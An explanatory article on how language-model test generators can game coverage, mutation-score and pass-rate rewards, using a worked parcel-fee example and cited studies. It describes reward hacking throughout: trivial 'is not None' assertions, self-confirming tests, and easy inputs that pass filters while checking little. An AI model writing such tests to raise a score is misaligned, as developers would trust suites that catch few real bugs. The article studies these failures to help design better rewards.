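# How test-writing models game coverage, mutation and pass-rate rewards

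## What test scores measure and how they can mislead

A unit test is a short piece of code that calls one function with chosen inputs and checks the result. Developers keep a collection of these tests, a test suite, next to the program and run it after each change, so that a test fails if somebody breaks the function. Writing tests takes a lot of time, so researchers and companies have turned to large language models to do it. A language model that writes unit tests is a *test generator*.

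Test generators write tests much faster than people can read them, so the tests are scored automatically. Some people use the score to filter out bad tests, while others use it as a reward to train the model to write higher-scoring ones. Common scores measure whether a test passes on a trusted version of the program, how much of the program it runs, and how many planted faults it detects. These are all useful properties, but a test can raise any of these scores while checking very little, and a model trained on the score may learn to write such tests.

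### Tests, coverage and mutants

Most unit tests contain an *assertion*, a line stating that some condition holds, for example that the result equals 4.5. A test fails if that condition is false or if the function raises an error the test did not allow for. The *oracle* is whatever determines whether the observed behaviour is right. It is usually the assertion, but a test without one still has a crude oracle, because a crash will make it fail.

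Scoring tests automatically requires a definition of correct behaviour. The usual approach is to treat one version of the program, the *reference implementation*, as correct. The most basic requirement on a generated test is *pass-on-reference*, which means that the test must pass when it runs on the reference implementation. If the reference has a bug, a test that expects the buggy answer meets this requirement, and a test that expects the right answer fails it.

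*Line coverage* is the share of a program's lines that a test suite executes. It is easy to compute, and it is useful because a test cannot find a bug in a line it never runs. But a test can run a line without checking that it works correctly. *Ockhamareto* (Huang, Harman and colleagues, 2026), a paper on training test generators, gives the example of the assertion `f(x) is not None`, which may run most of the function `f` but accepts nearly any result. An assertion that almost any implementation satisfies is called a *trivial assertion*.

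Mutation testing goes after the checking itself. A tool makes many copies of the program and plants one small change in each. Each copy is a *mutant*. A test *kills* a mutant when it passes on the reference implementation and fails on the mutant. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MIST-RL*, another method for training test generators, make their mutants by swapping `+` for `-`, turning `<` into `<=`, exchanging `and` for `or`, altering constants, and a few similar edits. The *mutation score* of a suite is then

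mutation score = mutants that at least one test in the suite kills / all mutants

Mutation testing takes more computation than measuring coverage, because the tool has to run the tests against every mutant. But a suite normally has to contain some real checks to score well.

### A worked example

For example, a hypothetical function prices a parcel. The basic fee is 5, each unit of weight above 10 adds 2, members pay half, and a weight of zero or less is an error.

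```python
def fee(weight, member):
    if not weight > 0:
        raise ValueError
    cost = 5
    if weight > 10:
        cost = cost + 2 * (weight - 10)
    if member:
        cost = cost / 2
    return cost
```

Here are two suites for it, written for pytest, a common Python testing tool. The weak one:

```python
def test_heavy_member():
    assert fee(12, True) is not None

def test_zero_weight():
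    try:
        fee(0, False)
    except ValueError:
        pass
```

And the strong one:

```python
def test_heavy_member():
    assert fee(12, True) == 4.5

def test_zero_weight():
    with pytest.raises(ValueError):
        fee(0, False)
```

Both suites pass on the reference implementation. The call for a member's parcel of weight 12 returns (5 + 2 × 2) / 2 = 4.5 and runs every line except the `raise`, which `fee(0, False)` runs. Both suites make these two calls, so both have 100% line coverage. On the reference implementation, a passing suite's line coverage depends only on which calls it makes, not on what it does with the results.

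Now plant six faults, one per mutant.

| Mutant | Change | Weak suite | Strong suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | `weight > 0` becomes `weight >= 0` | misses it | kills it: no ValueError at weight 0 |
| M2 | `weight > 10` becomes `weight >= 10` | cannot kill it | cannot kill it |
| M3 | subtracts the surcharge | misses it | kills it: 0.5 instead of 4.5 |
| M4 | doubles the cost for members | misses it | kills it: 18 instead of 4.5 |
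| M5 | sets `cost` to `None` | kills it: crash | kills it: crash |
| M6 | `raise` becomes `pass` | misses it | kills it: no ValueError at weight 0 |

The weak suite kills one mutant out of six. Its zero-weight test passes whether or not the function raises ValueError. The reference implementation raises the error and the `try` block suppresses it, while M1 and M6 wrongly return 5 and the test still passes. The suite kills M5 only because Python cannot add a number to `None`, so the function crashes before the assertion has a result to compare. This is a *crash kill*, in which the mutant raises an unexpected error and no assertion detects a wrong value.

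M2 differs from the original only at a weight of exactly 10, where the added term is 2 × 0, so the price stays the same. A mutant that behaves exactly like the original is an *equivalent mutant*, and no valid test can kill it. Excluding M2 raises the strong suite's score from 5 out of 6 to 5 out of 5 and leaves the weak suite with 1 out of 5.

The equivalent mutant is easy to spot in a program this small. Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014) point out in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness* that no algorithm can decide in general whether a mutant is equivalent, and checking the survivors by hand is slow and error-prone. They used a common shortcut, which counts a mutant as equivalent if the developers' entire test suite fails to kill it. They acknowledge that this overestimates the number of equivalent mutants. For one of their programs, it labelled 35% of all mutants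 equivalent. The shortcut could go badly wrong with a poor suite. In the fee example, if the weak suite were the only one, M1, M3, M4 and M6 would count as equivalent along with M2, and the weak suite would get a perfect score.

The strong suite has gaps too. A version of `fee` that gives everybody the member discount passes both tests, because neither checks the price for a non-member. Killing all five killable mutants shows that the suite detects those five faults, but not whether it detects the faults programmers really make.

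### Goodhart's law

The general worry about scores like these is Goodhart's law, popularly stated as "a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target". Goodhart (1975) was writing about monetary policy in the United Kingdom, in *Problems of monetary management*. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, quote his original formulation, that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". They describe the failure as using a helpful metric so heavily that further optimisation does nothing or does harm.

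Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, explains that the law is about real regularities, though it is easy to misread as a warning about flimsy correlations. These regularities depend heavily on the institutions in place when the data was collected, and they may disappear if those institutions change.

Suppose that, among ordinary unit tests, suites with higher scores tend to find more bugs. A plausible reason is that a person who calls `fee(12, True)` in a test has usually worked out what the price should be and asserts it, so measuring which code the tests run also gives a fair idea of how much they check. If somebody then selects tests for coverage alone, coverage is no longer a reliable sign of checking. A weak suite that runs the code without checking the result gets the same score as a strong one, and it is easier to write because its author never has to compute 4.5. So a score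 that tracks test quality in ordinary tests may stop tracking it once people, or a training process, select tests for that score.

The law describes a tendency, so researchers have to measure whether a particular score stops being reliable under a particular amount of pressure. Weak tests alone don't show that this has happened. A model can write `is not None` before it has been trained on any score, because human programmers write it too. To show that a reward caused the problem, researchers need to compare the trained model with the same model before that training, or with the same model trained under a different reward.

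### How well coverage tracks quality in ordinary tests

Software engineers have long disputed how strong the regularity was to begin with. The best-known study of the question is by Inozemtseva and Holmes. They took five large Java programs, the biggest with 724,000 lines of code, and drew random subsets of the tests that the developers had written. They drew 1,000 subsets at each size, from 3 tests up to 3,000 where a program had enough, which made 31,000 suites. For each suite they measured coverage and the share of killable mutants it killed.

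When Inozemtseva and Holmes compared test suites of the same size, they found only a low to moderate correlation between coverage and mutant kills. Across suites of different sizes, the rank correlation was between 0.79 and 0.95 (Kendall's τ, which is 1 when both measures put the suites in the same order and around 0 when they are unrelated). But a bigger suite runs more code and kills more mutants simply because it has more tests. Controlling for size lowered the correlation for the date library Joda Time from at least 0.80 to about zero. For Apache POI, which handles Microsoft documents, it fell from 0.94 to between 0.46 and 0.85, which is still useful. They concluded that coverage is good for finding the under-tested parts of a program but bad as a quality target.

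One of their side results is similar to the fee example. For each suite, they computed the share of mutants it killed among those whose changed line it ran. For the database HSQLDB, this share fell as coverage rose (τ of −0.35). The suites with higher coverage contained tests that ran a lot of code but killed few of the mutants in it. Developers wrote those tests without a language model.

Later work is more favorable to coverage. In *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size*, Chen, Gopinath and colleagues (2020), with Holmes among the co-authors, argue that drawing random suites of a fixed size is the wrong experiment. Developers don't set out to write exactly 30 tests. And since size, coverage and fault detection all rise together, holding size fixed will weaken the correlation between coverage and fault detection, regardless of which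 factors cause which.

They add a statistical objection for studies that ask whether a suite detects one particular real fault, yes or no. If a pool holds N tests, K of which detect the fault, then a random draw of n tests includes at least one of those K with probability

p = 1 − C(N − K, n) / C(N, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items out of a. For one fault the pool had 6,068 tests and 23 of them detected it. Drawing a tenth of the pool catches the fault 91% of the time. With a yes-or-no outcome this lopsided, the correlation with a normally distributed score cannot exceed 0.56, even for a perfect score. This objection hits a 2018 study of mutation scores by Papadakis and colleagues harder than it hits Inozemtseva and Holmes, who correlated coverage with a share of mutants and had no yes-or-no outcome.

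Chen and colleagues then ran a different experiment on 231 real faults. They went through the developers' tests in random order and kept a test only if it raised coverage or, in a second version, only if it killed a new mutant. Both methods selected tests that detected more faults than a random selection of the same size. For the same number of tests, selecting by coverage did at least as well as selecting by mutation until coverage could rise no further. After that, adding tests that killed new mutants continued to improve fault detection.

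Selecting tests for coverage worked here, but this is weak evidence against Goodhart's law because the procedure could only choose among tests that developers had written, assertions included. A test generator can also produce new tests whose assertions check almost nothing. Even with developer-written tests, when Chen and colleagues cut fault-detecting suites down to smaller ones with the same coverage, the reduced suites lost a substantial part of their ability to detect the fault. Most suites that they reduced using mutants instead kept that ability.

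Results from other studies of coverage vary. *On the Effectiveness of Snapshot Testing* (2026) reports that Kochhar and colleagues found a moderate correlation between coverage and effectiveness in one large system and a strong one in another, and that Chekam and colleagues found that fault detection rises markedly only once coverage is high. Inozemtseva and Holmes concede that their random suites rarely reached high coverage, so they could have missed such an effect.

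The findings above concern tests written by people or older tools. Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their Effectiveness?*, studied over 100,000 tests from 11 language models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet. The tests were for 318 Java methods with known bugs, and a suite detected a bug if one of its tests passed on the fixed version and failed on the buggy one. When the models saw the fixed version, the scores distinguished better models from worse ones well. Across models, both branch coverage (the share of a program's branches that the tests take) and mutation score had a correlation of 0.86 with the share of bugs detected, though this rests on only 13 data points. Suite size, the main confounder in the 2014 work, hardly mattered. Among suites from the same model, the correlations were weak, typically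 below 0.2 for coverage. When the models saw the buggy version, coverage was a poor guide to bug detection in every comparison.

The weak within-model result is more worrying for anyone who wants to train on these scores, because training and filtering usually choose among one model's outputs. But Zhao and colleagues compared random bundles of 100 methods each, whereas training typically compares several suites for the same function, and the link could be tighter there. They also did not train any of the models on coverage or mutant kills, so their results describe the relationship before the optimization pressure that Goodhart's law concerns.

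## How a test score becomes a filter or a training signal

Developers can use a test score in three ways. Filtering discards low-scoring tests without changing the model. Fine-tuning on the remaining tests trains the model to write more tests like them. Reinforcement learning scores the model's tests throughout training and repeatedly adjusts the model towards whatever scored well.

### Filtering the output

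A filter scores candidate tests and applies a rule. The rule may be a threshold, such as requiring each test to pass on the reference code and cover at least one new line. Meta's TestGen-LLM is an industrial filter of this general kind. The rule may also be a ranking, as in *best-of-n sampling*, where the generator writes n candidates and the filter keeps the one with the highest score.

A filter can only choose among the tests it gets. Suppose a generator writes the weak `fee` suite nine times out of ten and the strong one otherwise. Both suites have 100% line coverage, so best-of-8 by coverage always ties, and a random pick still gives the weak suite nine times out of ten. Best-of-8 by mutation score gives the strong suite if at least one of the eight is strong, which has probability 1 − 0.9⁸ = 57%.

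Even though the model stays the same, the tests that reach the developer are no longer typical of what it writes. The standard measure of this shift is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they come apart. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, use the formula

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

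for best-of-n. That is about 1.2 for 8 candidates and 5.9 for 1,000, so filtering harder does add pressure, but slowly.

### Fine-tuning on the survivors

The surviving tests can also become training data. Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, describe the usual procedure, rejection-sampling fine-tuning or RAFT. The model writes several responses to each prompt, and a scorer keeps only the best ones. Training then adjusts the model's weights to maximise

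sum over the kept responses of log π(response | prompt)

where π(response | prompt) is the probability that the model gives to the response. The updated model can then write a new batch. The score itself doesn't appear in this formula. It only determines which tests get in, and the model learns to imitate everything in them, including pointless assertions that sit next to good ones.

Filters for generated tests vary widely in strength. In *Reinforcement Learning from Automatic Feedback for High-Quality Unit Test Generation*, Steenhoek, Tufano and colleagues (2024) built a "golden" set of C# tests written by Codex, an early OpenAI code model. They kept tests that had correct syntax, contained an assertion, called the method under test, and had no duplicate assertions, conditionals or exception handling. This filter never runs the tests, so a C# version of `assert fee(12, True) is not None`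 would pass the filter. *Learning to Generate Unit Tests for Automated Debugging* (2025) uses a stricter filter. It plants errors in a correct program, keeps only generated tests that fail on a faulty version, and takes the expected answers from the correct program.

In *Synthesizing File-Level Data for Unit Test Generation with Chain-of-Thoughts via Self-Debugging*, Hua, Chen and colleagues (2026) repair tests as well as select them. DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model, writes a test file, and the system compares its pass rate, line coverage and mutation score with those of the developers' own tests. The model then tries to improve whichever measure is furthest behind, for up to five rounds. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a smaller open model, on the results raised its pass rate from 25% to 36% and its branch coverage from 13% to 44%.

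Most of that gain came from imitating the larger model, since fine-tuning on DeepSeek-R1's unrepaired files already gave 32% and 40%. The mutation scores in this experiment are hard to interpret. The same base model fine-tuned on developers' tests had a pass rate of only 9% but a mutation score of 99%, while the benchmark's human-written tests scored 71%. That would make sense if tests that fail on the reference implementation counted as killing mutants.

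Steenhoek and colleagues ran into two limits of fine-tuning only on tests that pass the filter. The training data contains no bad tests, so the model never gets a direct signal to avoid them. A strict filter may also leave too little data. When they added requirements for comments and descriptive names, the golden set shrank by a factor of 50, and the model trained on it improved on those two properties but got worse on the other five.

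### Reinforcement learning with PPO

In reinforcement learning, the model writes a test one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the finished test receives a reward. Steenhoek and colleagues used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), with the reward

R(x, y) = R̂(x, y) − β · KL(starting model, current model)

Here x is the prompt, y is the generated test, and R̂ is the test's score. In their system, a learned model that imitates their syntax-based checks produced this score. The second term penalises the model for drifting from where it started, and β sets the size of the penalty. Without this penalty, the model could produce very strange text as long as that text scored well.

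PPO next needs an *advantage* A for each token, which says how much better things turned out than expected. A second network, the value model, supplies the expectation. Carrino, Sassella and colleagues (2026), in *Are complicated loss functions necessary for teaching LLMs to reason?*, give the objective that training maximises. Leaving out the averaging over tokens, it is

E[ min( ρ · A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A ) ]

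where ρ is the token's probability under the model being updated, divided by its probability under the version that wrote the test. If A is positive, raising the token's probability improves the objective until ρ reaches 1 + ε, and after that there is nothing more to gain. If A is negative, the same holds for lowering it to 1 − ε. With ε = 0.2, for example, an update has no reason to make a token more than 20% likelier. So the clip limits each update, while the KL penalty limits the total distance from the starting model.

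These limits didn't keep training stable when Steenhoek and colleagues applied PPO directly to Codex. The model produced repetitive assertions or comments, or empty tests, so they first fine-tuned it on the golden set and then ran PPO.

### GRPO and the group of suites

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) drops the value model. It samples several outputs for the same prompt and uses their average reward as the expectation. In the version that Huang and colleagues use to train test generators, the advantage of suite i is

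A_i = r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_K)

They sample K = 8 suites per function. Their basic reward is 0.2 times the share of tests that pass on the reference implementation, plus 0.8 times the mutation score, or zero if the suite fails to run. A group of four suites could look like this:

| Suite | What it does | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | all tests pass, no mutants killed | 0.2 | −0.1 |
| B | all tests pass, no mutants killed | 0.2 | −0.1 |
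| C | all tests pass, 75% of mutants killed | 0.8 | +0.5 |
| D | fails to run | 0 | −0.3 |

The mean reward is 0.3. Training makes suite C more likely and the other three less likely, which is what the designer wants.

But suites A and B fall below the mean reward only because C raises it. If the model had written another useless suite in place of C, the rewards would be 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 0, with a mean of 0.15. The three useless suites would each get an advantage of +0.05, and training would reinforce them for being better than a suite that doesn't run. If all four suites had the same reward, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the group.

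The standard version of GRPO also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. In the original group the standard deviation is 0.3, so C's advantage becomes +1.67. In the group without C it is 0.087, so the advantage of the useless suites rises from +0.05 to +0.58. Xiong and colleagues found that this division made little difference in training on mathematics problems. But they rewarded answers only as right or wrong, so the finding may not apply to test suites with partial scores.

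Plain GRPO gives every token in an output the same advantage. Suppose one test in suite C kills all the mutants that the suite catches, and the other two only assert `is not None`. All three tests get +0.5, so training makes the trivial assertions more likely along with the good test. It can also make a good test less likely if the rest of its suite is bad. Huang and colleagues address this by adding separate credit for each test.

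GRPO learns from bad outputs, unlike fine-tuning on survivors. How much that matters is disputed, and the evidence comes from mathematics. Xiong and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model and got an average accuracy of 52.3% with RAFT, which trains only on good answers, and 56.3% with GRPO. An improved RAFT reached 56.1%. Training only on good answers quickly made the model's outputs less varied, which limited later progress. Carrino and colleagues found a much larger gap with a 0.5-billion-parameter model, where RAFT cut the average score on English benchmarks from 19.8 to 8.7 and GRPO raised it to 25.6. With their 1.5-billion-parameter model, the two methods were again close, at 36.0 and 37.3. Both methods identify bad outputs only by their low scores, so both will reinforce a useless test that scores well.

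### Why scoring is expensive

Reinforcement learning needs a huge number of scores. Huang and colleagues train for 240 steps, with 32 functions per step and 8 suites per function, for a total of 61,440 suites. Zhu and colleagues point out that the work for each suite grows with the number of mutants times the number of tests, so 5 tests and 100 mutants can mean 500 test runs.

A simple way to save time is to build the mutants for each function once and reuse them for every suite. Huang and colleagues cut scoring time this way from about 110 seconds per suite to about 1 second. Over the whole training run, scoring would take roughly 17 hours instead of 1,900, before spreading the work over many machines. Running tests and mutants still took about 60% of their training time.

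The model is more likely to learn what sorts of edits the mutation tool usually makes than to memorise the fixed pool. The training run covers at most 7,680 of the roughly 10,500 functions in the training set, so most functions should come up once or not at all.

Zhu and colleagues save time by no longer running a mutant once an earlier test has killed it. They say they also shrink the pool beforehand, keeping only "vulnerable" mutants for the reward calculation, such as those that a smoke test (a basic check that the program works at all) can kill. This is fast, but it could leave out subtle faults, in which case a test that catches one would get no reward for it.

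### RM-RF: predicting the score without running the test

Another option is to train a model to predict the score. *Less Is More* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to predict which human-written tests had high branch coverage, and kept those as training data. This filter, combined with several rule-based ones, raised the branch coverage of four fine-tuned test generators by 67% on average, and their tests found 21% more bugs. The rules removed many kinds of bad data, so the predictor accounts for only part of these gains.

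*RM-RF* (Bruches, Grebenkin and colleagues, 2026) presents a language model, also called RM-RF, that reads a source file, its existing tests and one new test. The model makes three yes-or-no predictions: whether the new test will compile and run successfully, whether it will increase coverage, and whether it will kill additional mutants.

The dataset has 22,285 examples in Java, Python and Go. About half are working tests written by Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. Most of the rest are human-written tests, many of which language models had deliberately broken with syntax errors, missing dependencies or checks, and similar faults. Bruches and colleagues ran every example to get its actual results, then fine-tuned models of several sizes to predict them.

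The best model had 7 billion parameters and an average F1 score of 0.69. (F1 combines the share of positive predictions that are right with the share of actual positives the model finds, and 1 is perfect.) It scored 0.76 for coverage, 0.69 for whether the test works and 0.63 for mutant kills. It averaged 0.59 before fine-tuning, so the training helped moderately. On tests that six other language models wrote for new projects, it mostly scored between 0.55 and 0.7.

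This approach is attractive because it is fast. A 22-billion-parameter version processed all the samples in under three hours, while building the projects and running the tests took several days.

Bruches and colleagues tested whether RM-RF could replace execution. For each test generator, they compared the share of useful tests that RM-RF predicted with the share they found by running the tests. A test counted as useful if it worked and increased either coverage or mutant kills.

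| Test generator | Useful when run | Useful according to RM-RF |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 36% | 33% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 30% | 29% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 30% | 27% |
| Devstral-small | 10% | 16% |
| DeepSeek-3.1 | 9% | 17% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 8% | 27% |

Bruches and colleagues conclude that RM-RF's predictions are close to the results of execution. The top three rows look good partly because errors in different languages cancel out. For GPT-5, RM-RF predicted 41% in Go, where the true figure was 67%, and 27% in Java, where it was 7%.

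The Gemini row shows a much bigger problem. Of every 100 Gemini tests, RM-RF accepts 27, but only 8 of the 100 are useful. Even if RM-RF accepts all 8, the other 19 tests, or 70% of those accepted, are useless by the study's own definition. That definition is generous, because `assert fee(12, True) is not None` counts as useful if no earlier test ran the same lines.

### Optimising against an imperfect scorer

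With RM-RF as the reward, a test generator could score well without testing well in two ways. It could write weak tests that really do increase coverage or mutation kills, which would also earn reward if the tests were run. Or it could write tests that RM-RF wrongly predicts will increase them. Bruches and colleagues found that RM-RF is particularly bad at detecting missing dependencies. A generator that sometimes omits an import would lose reward each time if its tests were run, but RM-RF might reward the broken test, and GRPO would then reinforce it. This is a prediction, since Bruches and colleagues didn't try RM-RF in reinforcement learning.

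Researchers have studied the same problem in models that predict human preferences. Gao and colleagues wanted to know what happens to true quality as a language model optimises a learned score. Human judgements were too expensive, so they let a large "gold" reward model play the part of the humans. They trained smaller proxy models on its judgements, optimised against the proxies, and watched the gold score. It first went up and then came down, while the proxy score kept rising. They call this *overoptimisation*. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, these curves fitted the gold score well:

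best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − β·d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β·log d)

The constants α and β are fitted separately for each setting, and this β is unrelated to the one in the PPO penalty. For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at d = α/β. Filtering alone can therefore also overoptimise if it picks from enough candidates.

Part of the explanation is just noise. If the proxy score is the true score plus an independent random error, selecting high proxy scores also selects lucky errors. When both are normally distributed,

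expected true gain = proxy gain × Var(true score) / (Var(true score) + Var(error))

If the errors vary as much as the true scores, only half of the apparent gain is real. The true score never falls in this formula, but Gao and colleagues saw it fall, so the errors must have been worse than simple noise. They may, for example, have become larger or more one-sided for unusual outputs. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that later work found the same rise and fall in a training method that has no separate reward model.

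Bigger proxy models and more training data gave higher gold scores and less overoptimisation. The KL penalty made the gold score level off earlier, much like stopping the training early, but didn't improve the gold score at a given distance from the starting model. Huang and colleagues say that staying close to the starting model prevents reward hacking in their test generator. Gao and colleagues' results suggest that it may only limit how far the hacking goes, although they warn that their finding could depend on the training settings. They also used a learned reward, whereas Huang and colleagues run the tests.

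Test scoring has a big advantage over human preferences because a computer can check the result RM-RF predicts. A developer could train on the predictions, periodically run a random sample of the tests, and stop training or retrain the scorer when its predictions become less accurate. This would catch tests that fool RM-RF, but not a test that covers a new line and makes only a trivial assertion.

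## Rewarding tests that pass: weak and self-confirming assertions

Requiring pass-on-reference filters out tests with wrong expected values. Such a test fails on a correct program and sends a developer looking for a bug that doesn't exist. To write `assert fee(12, True) == 4.5`, a model has to predict the price without running the code, and language models often get such predictions wrong. In *Learning to Generate Unit Tests for Automated Debugging*, models wrote tests from descriptions of programming tasks. The expected output was right only 57% of the time for GPT-4o and 40% for Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model.

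Those models date from 2024. Newer ones should be more accurate, but they still have the problem. Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, used Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from October 2025, to write tests for three large Python projects. The model received the result of each attempt and could revise the test for up to six turns. Even so, between 16% and 37% of the tests failed on both the correct and the faulty version of the code. Some of these failing tests made wrong assumptions about their environment, but only about 5% of them failed to load.

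So a filter needs a way to remove wrong tests. But `assert fee(12, True) is not None` is also a correct test, and it is much easier to get right than a test for the exact value, 4.5.

### Why vague assertions have the advantage

Suppose a generator writes 100 tests, 60 with a weak assertion and 40 with an exact one. On the reference implementation, 95% of the weak tests pass. Only 50% of the exact tests pass, because half of their expected values are wrong.

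| Style | Written | Pass rate | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 60 | 95% | 57 |
| Exact | 40 | 50% | 20 |

The filter keeps 77 tests, and 57 of them are weak. The weak share rises from 60% to 74%, even though every rejection was correct.

Fine-tuning on the surviving tests can compound this. If the model reproduces the mix in its training data and the pass rates stay the same, each round multiplies the ratio of weak to exact tests by 0.95/0.5 = 1.9. The weak share then goes from 74% to 84% after a second round and 91% after a third. The pass rates would probably change, though. The 20 surviving exact tests all have correct answers, so training on them may teach the model to predict values better. If exact tests also came to pass 95% of the time, the weak share would stop growing, but the filter would not reduce it.

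The same thing happens in GRPO. If two tests in a group of four pass, and the reward is 1 for passing and 0 for failing, the mean reward is 0.5.

| Assertion about `fee(12, True)` | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| `is not None` | 1 | +0.5 |
| `== 4.5` | 1 | +0.5 |
| `== 9` (forgets the member discount) | 0 | −0.5 |
| `== 14.5` (charges for the whole weight) | 0 | −0.5 |

The weak style averages +0.5, and the exact style averages (0.5 − 0.5 − 0.5)/3, or about −0.17. The three exact tests differ only in the number at the end, but GRPO applies the advantage to every token. Two failures make `==` less likely and one success makes it more likely, so this group pushes the model away from exact comparisons overall. Ideally, training would instead teach the model to write 4.5 rather than 9.

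With a weak share q and pass rates w for weak tests and e for exact ones, the expected advantages in a large group are

weak: (1 − q)(w − e)

exact: −q(w − e)

For the 60/40 mix above, these come to +0.18 and −0.27. Only the gap between the pass rates matters, and neither formula includes how much each test checks. The pressure should be strongest for complicated functions, where exact values are hardest to predict and a good test would be most useful. A test with no assertion is even more likely to pass.

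The pass rates in these examples are invented, so they give only the direction of the pressure.

### Exact tests with easy inputs

A designer could ban vague assertions by accepting only pairs of an input and an exact expected output, but this doesn't restrict which input is tested. For example, `assert fee(5, False) == 5` is exact and correct, but it triggers neither the surcharge nor the discount, and it kills only one of the six mutants, M5.

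*Learning to Generate Unit Tests for Automated Debugging* presents UTGen, a training method for this format, and measures how well models combine informative inputs with correct outputs. Each problem comes with faulty solutions whose faults are fairly subtle, since they pass between 50% and 95% of the hidden tests. The *attack rate* is how often the model's input makes a faulty solution and a correct one give different outputs, and *output accuracy* is how often the model's expected output is right. The model never saw a correct solution. In one condition, it saw only the task description and wrote any valid test. In the other, it also saw the faulty solution and had to write a test that exposed the fault.

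| Model | Attack rate: any test / exposing test | Output accuracy: any test / exposing test | Both: any test / exposing test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22% / 41% | 40% / 27% | 9% / 10% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 26% / 40% | 57% / 41% | 14% / 15% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 25% / 52% | 47% / 48% | 11% / 29% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 24% / 54% | 64% / 58% | 18% / 33% |
| GPT-4o | 24% / 55% | 57% / 60% | 17% / 33% |

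The small models show a clear trade-off between exposing faults and predicting outputs correctly. When Qwen2.5 7B tried to expose the fault, its attack rate rose by 14 points and its output accuracy fell by 16, so the share of tests that both exposed the fault and had the correct output hardly changed. The paper's explanation is that the inputs most likely to trigger errors are edge cases, whose outputs are harder to predict.

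This explanation fits the larger models less well. Qwen2.5 32B and GPT-4o doubled their attack rates without losing any accuracy. When GPT-4o tried to write tests that expose the fault, its expected output was right for 61% of the inputs that did expose it and 59% of those that didn't. For Qwen2.5 7B, the shares were 37% and 43%. So even the small model lost most of its accuracy whether or not the input exposed the fault. It may have chosen harder inputs, or the faulty code in the prompt may have made its predictions less accurate.

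The answers in UTGen's training data come from a correct program, so the model sees difficult inputs with the right outputs and an explanation of how to reach each one. After this training, Qwen2.5 7B had an attack rate of 42% and an output accuracy of 58%, and 20% of its tests succeeded on both measures. This result shows that a model can improve on both measures at once. The training was supervised fine-tuning with no reward for passing, so the result doesn't show what a model would do if passing were the goal.

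A model can also make its expected values more reliable by voting. In the debugging system that uses UTGen's tests, the model predicts each output eight times and keeps the most common answer. It discards the input if no answer gets more than half of the votes. Without this step, the share of faulty programs that Qwen2.5 7B repaired fell from 38% to 26%. But the inputs on which the predictions disagree are likely to be the hard ones, so voting probably favours easy inputs again.

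### Tests that compute their own answer

There is also a way to write an exact comparison that practically never fails:

```python
assert fee(12, True) == fee(12, True)
```

This is a *self-confirming test*, in which the code under test computes the expected value. It passes on every version of `fee` that returns a number. Mutant M3 makes both sides 0.5 and M4 makes both sides 18, so the test misses both faults. Like the `is not None` test, it kills only M5, which crashes.

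A self-confirming test can be less obvious than this:

```python
expected = fee(12, False) / 2
assert fee(12, True) == expected
```

This test checks a real requirement, that members pay half, and it kills M4. But it still passes under M3, which subtracts the surcharge for everybody and makes the full price 1 and the member's price 0.5. Testers often compare two runs of a program because they don't need to know the correct output of either. Such comparisons only catch faults that break the expected relation between the two outputs.

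Canedo (2026), in *Oracles That Cannot Fail*, studied this problem in a working air traffic control simulator. He calls an oracle *specification-anchored* if its expected value comes from constants, published procedures or other sources outside the code that the mutation tool changes. It is *state-anchored* if the expected value comes from that code, directly or through other functions. He lists three other places where the code under test can leak into a test: the width of a tolerance, a variable that sets the conditions for the comparison, and the code that sets up the scenario.

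His main example is the holding pattern, a racetrack-shaped path that an aircraft flies while it waits. A test checked that the path's width was within 6% of twice the aircraft's turn radius. But the test got the radius by calling the simulator's own turn-radius function at the aircraft's simulated speed. A mutant that lowers the speed from 230 to 200 knots makes the pattern 24% too narrow, but it reduces the expected width by the same percentage, so the test passes.

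In general, let m be the measured value and e the expected one, and suppose the test requires

1 − ε ≤ m/e ≤ 1 + ε

If a fault multiplies both values by k, the ratio is km/ke = m/e, so the fault can't change the test result, however many inputs are tried. This cancellation is exact when the tolerance is a percentage, as it was here. With a fixed tolerance, the difference between m and e would grow by a factor of k, so a large enough k could still make the test fail.

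Canedo then changed where the expected values came from and counted the mutants again:

- When he took the expected width and speed from published rules, the holding-pattern tests went from killing 12 of 46 mutants to killing 21. A single change, replacing the simulated speed with the published one, accounted for eight of the nine extra kills and added no assertion.
- He took a healthy test suite for another part of the simulator and made it read an expected value from the code under test. Its kills fell from 18 of 19 mutants to 14.
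- He repaired a third test and ran it against two sets of mutants. The repair gained three kills when the mutants included faults in the code that had produced the expected value, and none when they didn't.

In the third result, the test and the repair were identical in both runs, so the gain depended only on whether a fault could affect the expected value.

Canedo checked all 12 of the simulator's suites of property tests, which check general rules on many generated inputs. He found six cases of state anchoring in three suites. Two of them accounted for 11 of the 12 mutants that his repairs recovered. The other four made little difference, for example because the test allowed so much slack that the exact expected value didn't matter, or because another suite covered the same behaviour. Across four modules with 366 mutants, the property tests killed only three that the ordinary tests missed.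 Anchoring explains only part of this, because 15 of the 32 surviving mutants in the holding-pattern module were in functions that the property tests never called.

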